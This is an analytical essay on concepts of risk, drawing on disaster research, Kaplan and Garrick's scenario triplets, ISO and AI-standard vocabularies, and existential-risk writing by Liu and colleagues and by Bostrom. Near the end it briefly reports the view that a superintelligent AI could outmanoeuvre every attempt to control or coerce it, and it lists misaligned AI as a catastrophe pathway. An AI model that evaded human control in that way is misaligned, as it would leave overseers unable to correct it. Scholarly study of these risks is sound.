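Cardona and colleagues describe risk as a "convolution" of hazard and vulnerability. For floods of different sizes, this means multiplying the two at each intensity and adding up the results. Suppose a village of 1,000 people has a yearly probability of 0.01 of a great flood, which would kill 30% of them, and of 0.1 of a smaller flood, which would kill 1%. The great flood adds 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 3 expected deaths a year and the smaller one adds 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1, for a total of 4. Multiplying the population by the combined probability of 0.11 and the average vulnerability of 0.155 would give about 17, which is wrong because it doesn't match each vulnerability to the right size of flood.

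Much of the later literature drops E from the formula. ISDR's *Living with Risk* (2004), a review from the UN's disaster-reduction secretariat, gives the conventional notation as "Risk = Hazards x Vulnerability". *At Risk* also gives R = H × V, but calls it a "pseudo-equation", an apt name because some sources of vulnerability, such as a history of land seizures, can't be measured on a scale from 0 to 1. *At Risk* uses the formula to express the claim that risk requires both a hazard and vulnerability, though it considers zero vulnerability possible only in theory.

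Other researchers added factors such as "coping capacity", which means the resources that people can use to deal with a disaster. Villagrán de León lists several of the resulting formulas, including those from Dilley and colleagues (2005) and Hahn (2003).

| Formula for risk | Source | Risk when there is no hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard × Vulnerability | ISDR | Zero |
| Hazard × Vulnerability ÷ Coping capacity | Many agencies | Zero |
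| Hazard × Vulnerability × Deficiencies in preparedness | Villagrán de León | Zero |
| Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability | Dilley and colleagues | Zero |
| Hazard + Exposure + Vulnerability − Coping capacity | Hahn | Can be above zero |

The models are not arithmetically equivalent, although Villagrán de León writes that the end result should be the same whichever one an analyst uses. Hahn's sum gives a positive risk to a poor and crowded town that no hazard can reach, which contradicts the claim that risk requires both a threat and a vulnerability. Such a score may still be useful for ranking towns that all face some hazard, but it is not an expected loss. Dividing by coping capacity causes a different problem, because a community with no capacity would have an infinite risk.

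### Cardona's mutual conditioning

Omar-Darío Cardona, a Colombian engineer, ties hazard and vulnerability together more closely than these formulas do. In his view, they condition each other, so neither exists on its own. People are vulnerable only if something threatens them, and something threatens them only if it could reach and harm them. An earthquake in an empty desert, for example, is not a hazard because nobody is there to be harmed.

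Cardona and colleagues explain in the 2003 report that they use "hazard" as an equivalent of the Spanish *amenaza*, whose closest English translation is "threat". The Spanish word makes it easier to accept that a hazard is defined in relation to those it could hurt, because a threat has to be to someone, whereas people can describe an earthquake without mentioning anyone.

Cardona's account is the strongest form of the concurrence claim, because it implies that an analyst could not identify either hazard or vulnerability without referring to the other. In the burglary example, by contrast, the burglar and the unlocked door can each exist without the other, and only the risk needs both. On Cardona's account, the internet engineer's "dangling vulnerability", a weakness that no threat can exploit, would be a contradiction in terms.

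The view is useful because it requires an analyst to say what is vulnerable, and to what, before estimating anything. It also explains why the numbers in the village example had to come in pairs. But it makes the concurrence claim true by definition, so the claim can't be used to predict what anyone would observe. If "hazard" already means something able to harm the people in question, there can be no hazard where nobody can be harmed.

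It also fits poorly with some findings in disaster research. Cardona and colleagues write in their 2012 chapter for the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, that poverty and a lack of social support make people more vulnerable whatever the hazard. A planner can observe both in a town before knowing whether a flood or a heatwave will come first. They also describe new hazards as revealing weaknesses that were already there, which would be impossible if the weaknesses appeared only with the hazard. A milder version avoids these difficulties by holding that vulnerability is always vulnerability to some kind of event, but that the event need only be possible, not a current threat to the town.

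### Why exposure became a separate factor

At a meeting in Skopje in 1985, Cardona proposed dropping exposure from the UN formula. He argued that vulnerability already implied exposure, since a person out of a hazard's reach is not vulnerable to it. Many researchers did the same. In 2004 ISDR still mentioned exposure only as a concept that some disciplines add, mainly for the physical side of vulnerability.

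Climate researchers had defined vulnerability even more broadly. In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC treated it as a function of exposure, sensitivity and the capacity to adapt, and counted the size and speed of climate change as part of what made a place vulnerable. A stronger storm could therefore increase a town's vulnerability even if nothing in the town had changed, whereas disaster researchers would say that only the hazard had increased.

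The IPCC's 2012 report on extreme events separated exposure from vulnerability, in a chapter for which Cardona was one of two coordinating authors. The main reason was that a wealthy household on a floodplain is exposed but can afford to protect itself. PreventionWeb now also treats exposure as separate from susceptibility. Keeping them separate also helps in practice. Suppose that a coastal town of 1,000 people loses 2% of them in a storm, and that twenty years later, after it has grown to 2,000, a similar storm kills 1%. Both storms kill 20 people. A formula without exposure would show no change, even though each resident's danger had halved and twice as many people were living in the storm's path. Better houses might explain the lower death rate, while the number of people exposed is a matter for whoever decides where the town may build.

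UNDRR multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability on its public pages, but its official terminology, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2017, doesn't specify how they combine. It defines disaster risk as the potential loss in a given period, as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm, so a chemical leak counts as well as a flood. Exposure is the situation of people and property in hazard-prone areas. Capacity covers the strengths that people can draw on. Researchers added it partly because listing only weaknesses made people in poor countries look like helpless victims, and partly because a highly vulnerable community can still be good at, say, organising its own rescues.

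### Responses that create risk

Measures that reduce risk fit easily into the hazard, exposure and vulnerability model, since each lowers one of the factors. It is less clear where to put a measure that causes harm, for example when a response to a threat strengthens an unrelated hazard. Before a deadly flood and mudslide in Algiers in 2001, the authorities had cut and burned the forest on the mountain above the city and blocked the storm drains, to deny terrorists a hiding place. According to Wisner and colleagues, both actions made the flood worse.

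The IPCC changed its definition of risk in its Sixth Assessment Report, whose main volumes appeared in 2021 and 2022. Risk is now the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems, and it can arise from people's responses to climate change as well as from climate change itself. A response can fail to achieve its aim, or it can succeed and do damage elsewhere. For example, a country that plants large areas with crops for fuel may reduce its emissions but push up the price of food.

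The older terms can describe some of these effects. A dike that encourages people to settle behind it increases their exposure, and the flood is still the hazard. The fuel crops are harder to fit in, because the policy itself can cause poor families to go hungry without any storm or drought. Under the newer definition, an assessment of a government's climate plan has to consider the plan itself as a possible source of harm.

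### Whether lower vulnerability has reduced deaths

If vulnerability matters as much as disaster researchers believe, similar hazards should kill fewer people where people are better protected. The Red Cross compared 2,557 disasters from 1991 to 2000, grouping countries by the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education.

| Level of human development | Deaths per disaster | Loss per disaster |
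|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,052 | $79 million |
| Medium | 145 | $209 million |
| High | 23 | $636 million |

An average disaster killed about 46 times as many people in the least developed group of countries as in the most developed, but cost an eighth as much, since richer countries have more property to lose. The gap in deaths is too large to ignore, but the comparison did not adjust for the strength of the hazards or the number of people exposed to them. It also depends on what each country recorded as a disaster. An event that wrecks expensive buildings and kills nobody is more likely to enter the records of a rich country, which lowers that country's average death toll. Even the death toll of a single disaster can be uncertain, and different counts for the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California gave 33, 57 and more than 150 deaths.

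Later studies divided deaths by the number of people exposed. *Declining Vulnerability to River Floods and the Global Benefits of Adaptation* (Jongman et al., 2015) used flood models to estimate how many people were in flooded areas between 1980 and 2010, and compared this with reported deaths. The share of exposed people who died fell as incomes rose. *Empirical Evidence of Declining Global Vulnerability to Climate-Related Hazards* (Formetta and Feyen, 2019) did the same for several kinds of weather disaster, and found that the global average death rate among exposed people was 6.5 times lower in 2007–2016 than in 1980–1989. The rate fell most steeply with income in the poorest countries, but it remained much higher there than in rich countries.

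Dividing deaths by the exposed population rules out the explanation that fewer people were exposed, but leaves others. Governments and insurers record small disasters more fully than they used to, which adds many exposed people and few deaths to the later years. A handful of catastrophes can also dominate a decade's death toll, so a decade that has few of them by chance may make the world seem safer than it is. The estimates of who was exposed come from models and maps, which are less reliable for the 1980s.

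Deaths from severe cyclones have fallen sharply within one country, Bangladesh. Haque and colleagues, in *Reduced Death Rates from Cyclones in Bangladesh* (2012), put the deaths from the 1970 cyclone at 500,000, though other estimates are nearer 300,000. A cyclone in 1991 killed about 140,000 people. Cyclone Sidr, also very severe, killed 4,234 in 2007, although the population had roughly doubled since 1970. Haque and colleagues credit the decline to early warnings, shelters, evacuation plans, embankments, replanted coastal forest and greater public awareness.

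The storms differed, however. The 1970 surge arrived close to high tide, and Sidr came ashore near the Sundarbans, a thinly populated mangrove forest that absorbed some of its force. These differences could explain part of the fall in deaths, but they would have to be enormous to explain a 97% drop between 1991 and 2007. Improved protection more likely explains most of it. It is harder to say which improvement helped most, because Bangladesh introduced many of them over the same years, while its people were also becoming richer and better educated.

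The success depended on lower exposure as well as lower vulnerability in the strict sense. A family that hears a warning and walks to a concrete shelter on higher ground is less exposed because it is no longer where the water will be. Studies that count exposed people by where they live would record this as a fall in vulnerability instead.

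## Definitions of risk built on scenarios and uncertainty

General risk theorists want definitions that suit reactors, investments and storms alike, so they describe risk by what might happen, how uncertain it is and how bad it would be. They see threat and vulnerability as useful labels for parts of a scenario, but not as the components of risk. They can therefore mostly avoid deciding whether a family that walks to a cyclone shelter has become less exposed or less vulnerable. Definitions differ on this, although nobody disputes what the family did or how much safer it is.

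### Kaplan and Garrick's triplets

Two consultants on nuclear safety proposed the best-known definition of this kind. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a "triplet", made up of a scenario (s), its probability (p) and a measure of the damage (x). The risk is the whole set of triplets:

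R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

A hazard is the same set without the probabilities. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. UN experts had agreed on a quite different definition in 1979, in which the hazard was itself a probability.

Kaplan and Garrick also write, more loosely, that risk equals hazard divided by safeguards. This agrees with the concurrence claim that there is no risk without a hazard. But under this formula, safeguards can never reduce a risk to zero, so nothing that faces a hazard is completely invulnerable to it.

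### One attack as three scenarios

The hospital that feared a file-locking gang shows how using triplets changes an analysis. The hospital had estimated a 0.3 chance of an attack in a year and a 0.5 chance that an attack does harm, given its old mail program and shared backups. Suppose a harmful attack costs $2 million on average. The TVC formula then gives an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 × $2 million = $300,000 a year. An analyst using triplets might describe the same danger as the following set of scenarios.

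| Scenario | Probability in a year | Loss | Chance of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gang locks the records, but the backups survive | 0.10 | $200,000 | 0.15 |
| The gang locks the records and the backups in an ordinary week | 0.04 | $2 million | 0.05 |
| The gang locks both during a flu epidemic, when the wards are full | 0.01 | $20 million | 0.01 |

The expected loss is still $300,000, but two-thirds of it now comes from a scenario with a one in 100 chance of happening. Plotting the last column against the losses gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. They regard the curve as the risk, and its average as a poor substitute. They object to the phrase "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent small loss. A hospital that lost exactly $300,000 every year could budget for it, whereas a single loss of $20 million might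 close the hospital.

The table also makes the effect of a remedy easier to see. If the hospital moved its backups somewhere the gang could never reach, the second and third scenarios would become the first. The expected loss would fall to $30,000, but the chance of some harm would remain 0.15. A security analyst would say that the hospital had fixed a vulnerability. But if vulnerability means the chance that an attack does harm, it has not changed, and the whole improvement is a reduction in consequence. An analyst using the table does not have to choose between these descriptions, and can add a burst pipe in the server room as another scenario without deciding whether a pipe is a threat.

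The table also loses information, because each probability now combines facts about the gang with facts about the hospital. The 0.10 in the first row is a 0.3 chance of an attack times a one in three chance that the attack ends that way, but the table doesn't record the split. If the police arrested half the gang, the analyst would have to go back to the original working to find out what to change. The table also doesn't show that one figure should come from an intelligence officer and the other from an engineer. RAND's method did, which was a practical advantage. An analyst can recover the split by drawing each scenario as an event tree, a diagram that branches at every step. The first branch is whether the gang attacks and the later ones are whether the defences hold, so the tree separates the threat from the vulnerability again, though under other names.

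### Risk as a state of knowledge

Kaplan and Garrick's probabilities describe what somebody knows. They give the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in for his mail carried no risk, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. They would have entered different probabilities in the table for the same situation because they knew different things. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk is relative to the observer, and that "absolute risk" always turns out to be somebody else's perception.

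Kaplan and Garrick add that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same risk. This is hard to accept when evidence is thin, because reasonable people can start from different assumptions, and a few observations will not make them agree. Kaplan and Garrick also allow for uncertainty about the frequencies. The hospital's analyst, for example, may not know whether such attacks succeed once in four years or once in forty. They therefore replace the single risk curve with a family of curves, each marked with the analyst's confidence that the true frequency lies below it.

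The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) relies even more on uncertainty, defining risk in ISO 31000, its guidelines on managing risk, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The companion vocabulary, ISO 31073, repeats the definition and describes uncertainty as the root source of risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted this vocabulary word for word as *Risk Management* (2022). An effect is any deviation from what an organisation expected, so it can be good or bad. ISO also notes that a threat to one party may be an opportunity for another. For example, a drought that ruins one farmer may raise the price of another's crop.

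ISO defines a "risk source" as an element that "alone or in combination" can give rise to risk. A burglar and an unlocked door are both risk sources, since they can cause a loss in combination. Because the definition also allows a source to give rise to risk alone, somebody can accept it without accepting the concurrence claim. ISO defines vulnerability as the intrinsic properties of something that make it susceptible to a risk source. But it says that people usually express risk through sources, events, consequences and likelihood, and vulnerability is not on that list. ISO's ways to treat a risk include removing the source, changing the likelihood and changing the consequences, but that list also omits vulnerability, so buying a better lock counts as changing the likelihood.

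ISO is less careful with "threat". It defines a threat as a potential source of danger or harm, but a note adds that a threat is a situation in which loss is likely. A large asteroid would fit the definition but not the note, because it could cause harm but is unlikely to.

### Vulnerability as conditional risk

The Society for Risk Analysis asked a committee led by Terje Aven to write a glossary. The committee thought it unrealistic to expect the field to agree on one set of definitions, since earlier attempts had failed. *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) therefore lists seven acceptable definitions of risk, from "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" to several that refer to uncertainty about consequences. The committee lists ways of measuring risk separately and insists that no measure is the risk itself. One of these measures is Kaplan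 and Garrick's triplet. Another adds the background knowledge behind the numbers, to distinguish a probability of 0.15 based on ten years of records from one that somebody guessed. The committee also lists expected loss, but cautions that it can be informative only for large populations and for the risk to an individual.

Aven and colleagues define a threat as a risk source. The word "threat" is used mostly, but not only, in security. A hazard is a risk source whose potential consequences involve harm. One of their definitions of vulnerability is risk conditional on the occurrence of a risk source, such as the risk given that an attack or a flood has occurred.

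For the hospital, this means dividing the probability of each of the three scenarios by 0.3, the chance of an attack. Given an attack, there is a one in three chance of losing $200,000, about a 13% chance of losing $2 million and about a 3% chance of losing $20 million. Otherwise the attack does no harm. The expected loss given an attack is $1 million, and multiplying this by 0.3 gives the earlier figure of $300,000.

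RAND would put the hospital's vulnerability at 0.5, whereas one measure of it under this definition is $1 million. The second figure already includes the severity of the harm, so it replaces both V and C in the TVC formula. An analyst who multiplied a vulnerability defined this way by consequence would count the damage twice.

Conditional risk fits the milder version of Cardona's view, because the analyst has to name a risk source but can suppose one that is absent or unlikely.

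### Vulnerability as the state of a system

Yacov Haimes, a systems engineer at the University of Virginia, started from the system at risk. Engineers describe a system by its states, the quantities that determine how it behaves at a given moment. A hospital's states might include the number of free beds, the fuel in its generator and the number of patient charts available on paper. *On the Complex Definition of Risk* (Haimes, 2009) describes vulnerability as depending on these states, the initiating event and when the event occurs.

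This makes vulnerability relative to a specific threat. If the gang locks the records, the paper charts matter a great deal and the fuel does not matter. In a power cut, the fuel may matter most. A single vulnerability score for the hospital would average over both threats and be a poor guide to either. It would also go out of date, because the hospital's states change from week to week. The flu epidemic in the third scenario is one such change, and it makes the same attack ten times as damaging.

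The likelihood of an attack can also depend on the states. In *On the Complex Quantification of Risk*, Haimes (2011) applies the approach to terrorism and argues that a threat, its probability and the condition of its target can all be interdependent. One improvement to the target can therefore lower both the threat and the vulnerability, as the visible barriers did when they deterred half the attackers.

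Aven (2011), in *On Some Recent Definitions and Analysis Frameworks for Risk, Vulnerability, and Resilience*, objected that the scheme is inconsistent because it includes a probability in risk but treats vulnerability as simply a manifestation of the system's states. Aven preferred a framework in which both concepts include uncertainty. The two views differ when nobody has checked the hospital's generator. On the states view, the hospital's vulnerability to a power cut depends on how much fuel is in the tank, whatever anyone believes about it. On Aven's view, doubt about the fuel is part of the vulnerability. The states view may be more useful to a maintenance engineer, who can fill a low tank, but someone who must decide today whether to buy another generator needs Aven's.

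### What AI standards inherited

Most of the risk vocabulary in AI rules and standards comes from these general definitions. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition is almost identical in wording to the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product-safety standards are based. It does not cover opportunities, and it mentions neither threats nor vulnerabilities.

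Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, prefer this kind of definition to the one in ISO 31000, which they think better suits an organisation managing its own affairs. A company could meet all its objectives while its product harmed people who had never bought it. ISO does ask organisations to consider the needs of everyone their decisions affect, so the definitions differ partly in emphasis. Touzet and colleagues also build on Kaplan and Garrick's triplet, from which they conclude that an AI model's capabilities are a source of risk, not the risk itself. For instance, a high score on a test of hacking skill does not show who would use the model, against whom, or how much damage would follow. They reserve "threat modelling" for scenarios with an adversary who means to cause harm.

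Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses ISO's terms to describe six kinds of catastrophe, each as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin concedes that the choice of which risk source to call the hazard is partly subjective. The malicious user is just as necessary to the scenario, and an analyst in the security tradition would have started with that user.

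*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier catalogue, combines the AI Act's definition of risk with ISO's definition of a risk source. It lists risk sources for general-purpose AI, from the training data to the effects on society, and treats "hazard" as essentially the same concept. Its risk sources can include shortcomings in the measures meant to control risk, which a security analyst would call vulnerabilities. "Risk source" is therefore broad enough to cover both threats and vulnerabilities, the two parts of the concurrence claim.

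In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) at Trinity College Dublin built an ontology that separates threats from vulnerabilities. An ontology is a formal list of concepts and relations that software can read, and this one is meant to let companies and regulators exchange records about AI risks. It classes threats and hazards as types of risk source, and defines a vulnerability as a property of an entity, such as an AI system or one of its components, that makes the entity susceptible to a risk source. It also distinguishes a risk's direct consequences for objectives from its eventual impact on people and society, which addresses the complaint that ISO's terms centre on the organisation.

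One of Golpayegani and colleagues' test cases is an invented exam monitor called Proctify, which raises an alarm when a student looks away from the screen. A flaw in its facial analysis would be a vulnerability of a component. The definition is also wide enough to include a student who is more susceptible to harm because her disability makes her look away often, although all their examples concern the machine. Vulnerability has a small role in practice. Their companion vocabulary provides 44 risk sources and 20 controls but has no list of vulnerabilities.

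### Finding the missing scenarios

A set of triplets is only as good as its list of scenarios. Critics made this point about the Reactor Safety Study, a US government study of nuclear accidents published in 1975. They argued that the list of possible accidents is infinite, so any analysis leaves some out, and that those are the ones to worry about. Kaplan and Garrick accept the premise but reply that it applies equally to whatever a country does instead of building reactors. It does apply to the alternatives, but less to older technologies, because people have had more time to learn how they fail.

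They also suggest adding a final category, "other", for everything nobody has thought of. Its probability can rest on evidence like any other, because the analyst always knows that no such accident has happened yet. Suppose reactors have run for a total of 500 years without an accident from outside the list. An analyst who began with no view about the rate would now estimate it at one in 500 per reactor per year. For a country with 100 reactors, that means an unforeseen accident about every five years. A clean record of that length is therefore weak reassurance unless the reactors' design also gives the analyst good reasons to expect a lower rate. The analyst also can't tell from the record how severe such an accident would be.

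Giving the "other" category a probability does not help anyone discover what is in it. Listing threats and vulnerabilities can help, which is a good argument for using them. People tend to answer the open question "What can happen?" with whatever happened last. Asking who or what could harm the hospital, and then where the hospital is weak, gives the analyst specific places to look. For example, three sources of harm (the gang, a resentful administrator and a flood) and three weaknesses (the mail program, the shared backups and a single power line) make nine pairs. A few are empty, since a flood does not exploit a mail program, but pairing the administrator with the shared backups suggests a scenario missing from the table, in which one member of staff deletes everything. As NIST warned, the method becomes unwieldy with long lists. Fifty sources and 100 weaknesses make 5,000 pairs.

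A workshop in June 2005 gives some evidence that the starting question matters. Haimes (2006), in *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, reports that about 60 experts split into four teams to list sources of risk to the computer systems that control infrastructure such as pipelines and power grids. One team played attackers, and the other three represented the systems' owners and operators, their manufacturers, and government and industry bodies. The combined list ranged from intruders searching through rubbish to manufacturers with little incentive to make their products secure, and less than 10% of the detailed entries overlapped.

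The overlap could also be low because teams described the same problem in different words, and nobody had a complete list to check how much all four had missed. Even so, the result favours asking about threats and weaknesses, as long as the analyst asks other questions too. A team that thought only about attackers would probably have overlooked much of what the manufacturers and regulators noticed. Kaplan and Garrick's definition allows an analyst to find scenarios this way and then estimate those scenarios without the labels.

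Gipiškis and colleagues intend their AI catalogue as another such aid. They expect engineers to use it as a checklist, alongside hiring experienced specialists, and caution that it is not exhaustive. A checklist can only contain dangers that somebody has already thought of, so it is more useful for remembering known dangers than for anticipating new ones.

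## Hazards and vulnerabilities in the study of existential risk

Much of the best-known work on existential risk starts from a list, usually of events such as an asteroid strike, a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI that people can't control. Researchers ask whether each event could end humanity and how to prevent it. Critics of this approach would rather start by studying the society that the event would hit. They think a series of smaller shocks, none of which would be on the list, could also end humanity.

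### Events large enough to end humanity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), which calls a risk existential if it could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people they would affect, and by severity, meaning how badly each person would suffer. Existential risks are at the extreme of both, with crushing harm that reaches every later generation.

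Bostrom's refined version of 2013 refers to "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity could die out before reaching it, never reach it, reach it in an irredeemably flawed form, or reach it and then ruin everything. A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp, then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, doubt in their critique *Democratising Risk* (2021) that many people would agree. Philosophers also disagree about what humanity would lose. Greaves discusses whether to define the loss in terms of potential or of expected value in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023).

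The definition of existential risk covers only outcomes, so it doesn't commit researchers to starting with hazards. Their approach became hazard-centred because they mostly looked for single events that could cause such an outcome directly and fairly quickly.

The best argument for doing so is that no society could withstand some hazards. For example, if a physics experiment accidentally produced "strange matter" that converted all the ordinary matter around it, the whole planet would be destroyed, including any bunkers, food stores and competent governments. Physicists have analysed this possibility and consider the chance negligible. Everyone is fully exposed and fully vulnerable to such an accident, and no policy could change that, so the only way to reduce the risk is to make the accident less likely.

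This argument applies to only some of the catastrophes usually listed as existential risks. A large asteroid or volcanic eruption could kill most of its victims by darkening the sky and ruining harvests, so people with refuges, or with food that grows without sunlight, would have a better chance of surviving. The argument is harder to apply to a superintelligent AI. On one common account, such an AI would outmanoeuvre every attempt to persuade, control or coerce it, so a society's resilience would help little.

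### Boring apocalypses

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, broadly accept Bostrom's account of the outcome to avoid. They object that researchers have studied too few of the routes to it. Writing from the standpoint of law and policy, they take three factors from disaster research and propose that

Existential Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

For Liu and colleagues, a hazard is an external source of danger ("what kills us"), and a vulnerability is a weakness in social, political, economic or legal systems that makes humanity more likely to succumb ("how we die"). Exposure is the interface between the two. They put no numbers into the formula. Like the "pseudo-equation" in *At Risk*, it is a claim about what has to be present for there to be a risk.

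They also claim that an existential hazard is sufficient for an existential outcome but not necessary. The claim that it is sufficient seems to conflict with the formula, since the product is zero if vulnerability or exposure is zero, however large the hazard. The two are compatible only if some vulnerability and exposure are always present, as they are for humans, who need air and all live on one planet.

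The second half is the more original claim. If a society is fragile and interdependent enough, an ordinary shock could start a chain of failures that ends in catastrophe. Liu and colleagues quote the historian Niall Ferguson's comparison with a sandcastle that collapses under one more grain of sand. They still think a vulnerability cannot turn into a catastrophe without some outside input, so they keep the concurrence claim and drop only the assumption that the hazard has to be enormous.

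They sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Three of the four kinds correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention. Each kind of vulnerability has a matching kind of exposure.

| Kind | Vulnerability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Comes with existing, such as the need for food, water and air | Comes with living on Earth, such as being within reach of supervolcanoes |
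| Passive | Comes from failing to act, such as having no asteroid defence although the technology exists | An indirect result of arrangements meant for something else, such as extreme climate change |
| Active | Comes from acting without enough care, such as growing the same few staple crops everywhere, which one engineered disease could wipe out | A direct result of activities meant for something else, such as sending messages to aliens who may be hostile |
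| Intentional | People keep it knowingly and for a purpose, such as missiles that are ready to launch on a warning that may be false | People choose it knowingly, such as keeping nuclear weapons as a deterrent |

Liu and colleagues further divide the passive and active vulnerabilities into built, institutional and cultural ones. A centralised electricity grid that a solar flare could knock out is a built vulnerability. The lack of an effective global body for managing crises is an institutional one, and distrust of government that leads people to ignore disaster warnings is a cultural one. They classify vulnerabilities to show where law and policy can help. Governments cannot change people's need for air, but they can fund an asteroid defence or change the rules for launching missiles.

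The missiles also show why some known vulnerabilities persist. Missiles that could never go off by accident would be safer, but they would also be slower to respond and might deter less, so governments accept some danger in return for readiness. People make similar choices about exposure. After Hurricane Katrina, some argued for abandoning New Orleans. The US government instead spent billions on rebuilding and encouraged residents to return, although it knew the city would remain unsafe.

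Liu and colleagues list misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals diverge from people's, as another intended vulnerability. It fits the category badly, because they define an intended vulnerability as a weakness that somebody knowingly creates or maintains for a purpose, and a company that released a misaligned system would more likely have been careless or mistaken. They also list AI among the technologies that pose existential hazards and among the indirect exposures. An analyst who filled in the formula from their lists could therefore count AI three times, once under each factor.

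Their approach is more useful for finding side effects that a list of hazards would miss. AI-assisted surveillance, for example, might catch somebody engineering a pandemic, so an analyst working hazard by hazard would list it as a defence. But it could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. It might also reveal the location of nuclear weapons that a country relies on keeping hidden, which would make nuclear war more likely. Liu and colleagues also worry that a simple technical remedy for one hazard could give politicians an excuse to put off harder changes.

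The evidence that lesser shocks could end humanity is thin. Liu and colleagues rely mainly on histories of civilisations that collapsed, but those collapses were limited in extent, and people elsewhere carried on. They reply that once-separate civilisations have now merged, so a modern collapse might leave nobody outside it. This is a good reason to expect a modern collapse to spread further than earlier ones did, but extinction would also require that no group of survivors anywhere could feed itself. The histories are better evidence for a danger covered by the other half of Bostrom's definition, a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

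### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) uses "vulnerable" differently. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

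According to the hypothesis, if technology continues to develop, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features.

1. States cannot watch and stop people reliably enough to prevent every individual or small group from doing something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
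2. States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when national security is at stake.
3. People and governments have the usual wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts more than a decade. In a population of eight billion, 15% is 1.2 billion people. That share is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined, but far short of extinction. Bostrom chose the threshold because he thought harm on that scale could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true,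 but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

He uses "vulnerability" for two things. One is a lasting weakness in the world order, since he calls the gaps in policing and global governance "Achilles' heels". The other is a situation that he says opens when somebody discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction, and closes when protection becomes affordable. In the terms of the internet engineer's glossary, the weakness is "dangling" until the discovery supplies a matching threat, so the second kind of vulnerability is a weakness combined with a threat. The third feature of the default condition is also closer to a threat than to a vulnerability, because it includes people who intend harm.

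Bostrom's types of vulnerability differ in who does the damage and why. He calls the first "easy nukes". After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If anyone could instead have built one from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery, and one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the penalty, about 8,000 people would now be willing and able to do it. The number of attackers needed to threaten civilisation depends on how much harm each can do. A small nuclear device that took five semi-skilled people a year to build might not put civilisation at risk, but a germ that took the same effort and could kill billions would.

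In "safe first strike", the danger comes from powerful governments with ordinary motives. Nuclear submarines helped stabilise the Cold War because they let each superpower retaliate after an attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had a strong reason to attack first. Bostrom notes that a race to build superintelligent AI could work in a similar way, since the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a less careful developer.

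In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, catastrophe does not require a powerful actor. He imagines a climate so sensitive to greenhouse gases that the world would be heading for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. Millions of people would still have reasons to drive and burn coal, and each would add only slightly to the disaster.

The last type is an accident in which even careful and well-coordinated people go ahead because they have misjudged the danger. His example is the strange-matter experiment, and a real miscalculation shows how such an accident could happen. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of six megatons, and eight at most. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. In the 1940s, scientists on the American bomb project had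 calculated, fortunately correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere.

### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom considers whether restricting technology could make a vulnerable world safe. He thinks that stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate for ever. He finds selective restraint more promising, and calls it differential technological development. Researchers would slow down dangerous technologies, such as enriching uranium with lasers, and speed up protective ones, such as monitoring disease outbreaks. This gives humanity more time, but it does not solve the problem if destruction remains easier than protection.

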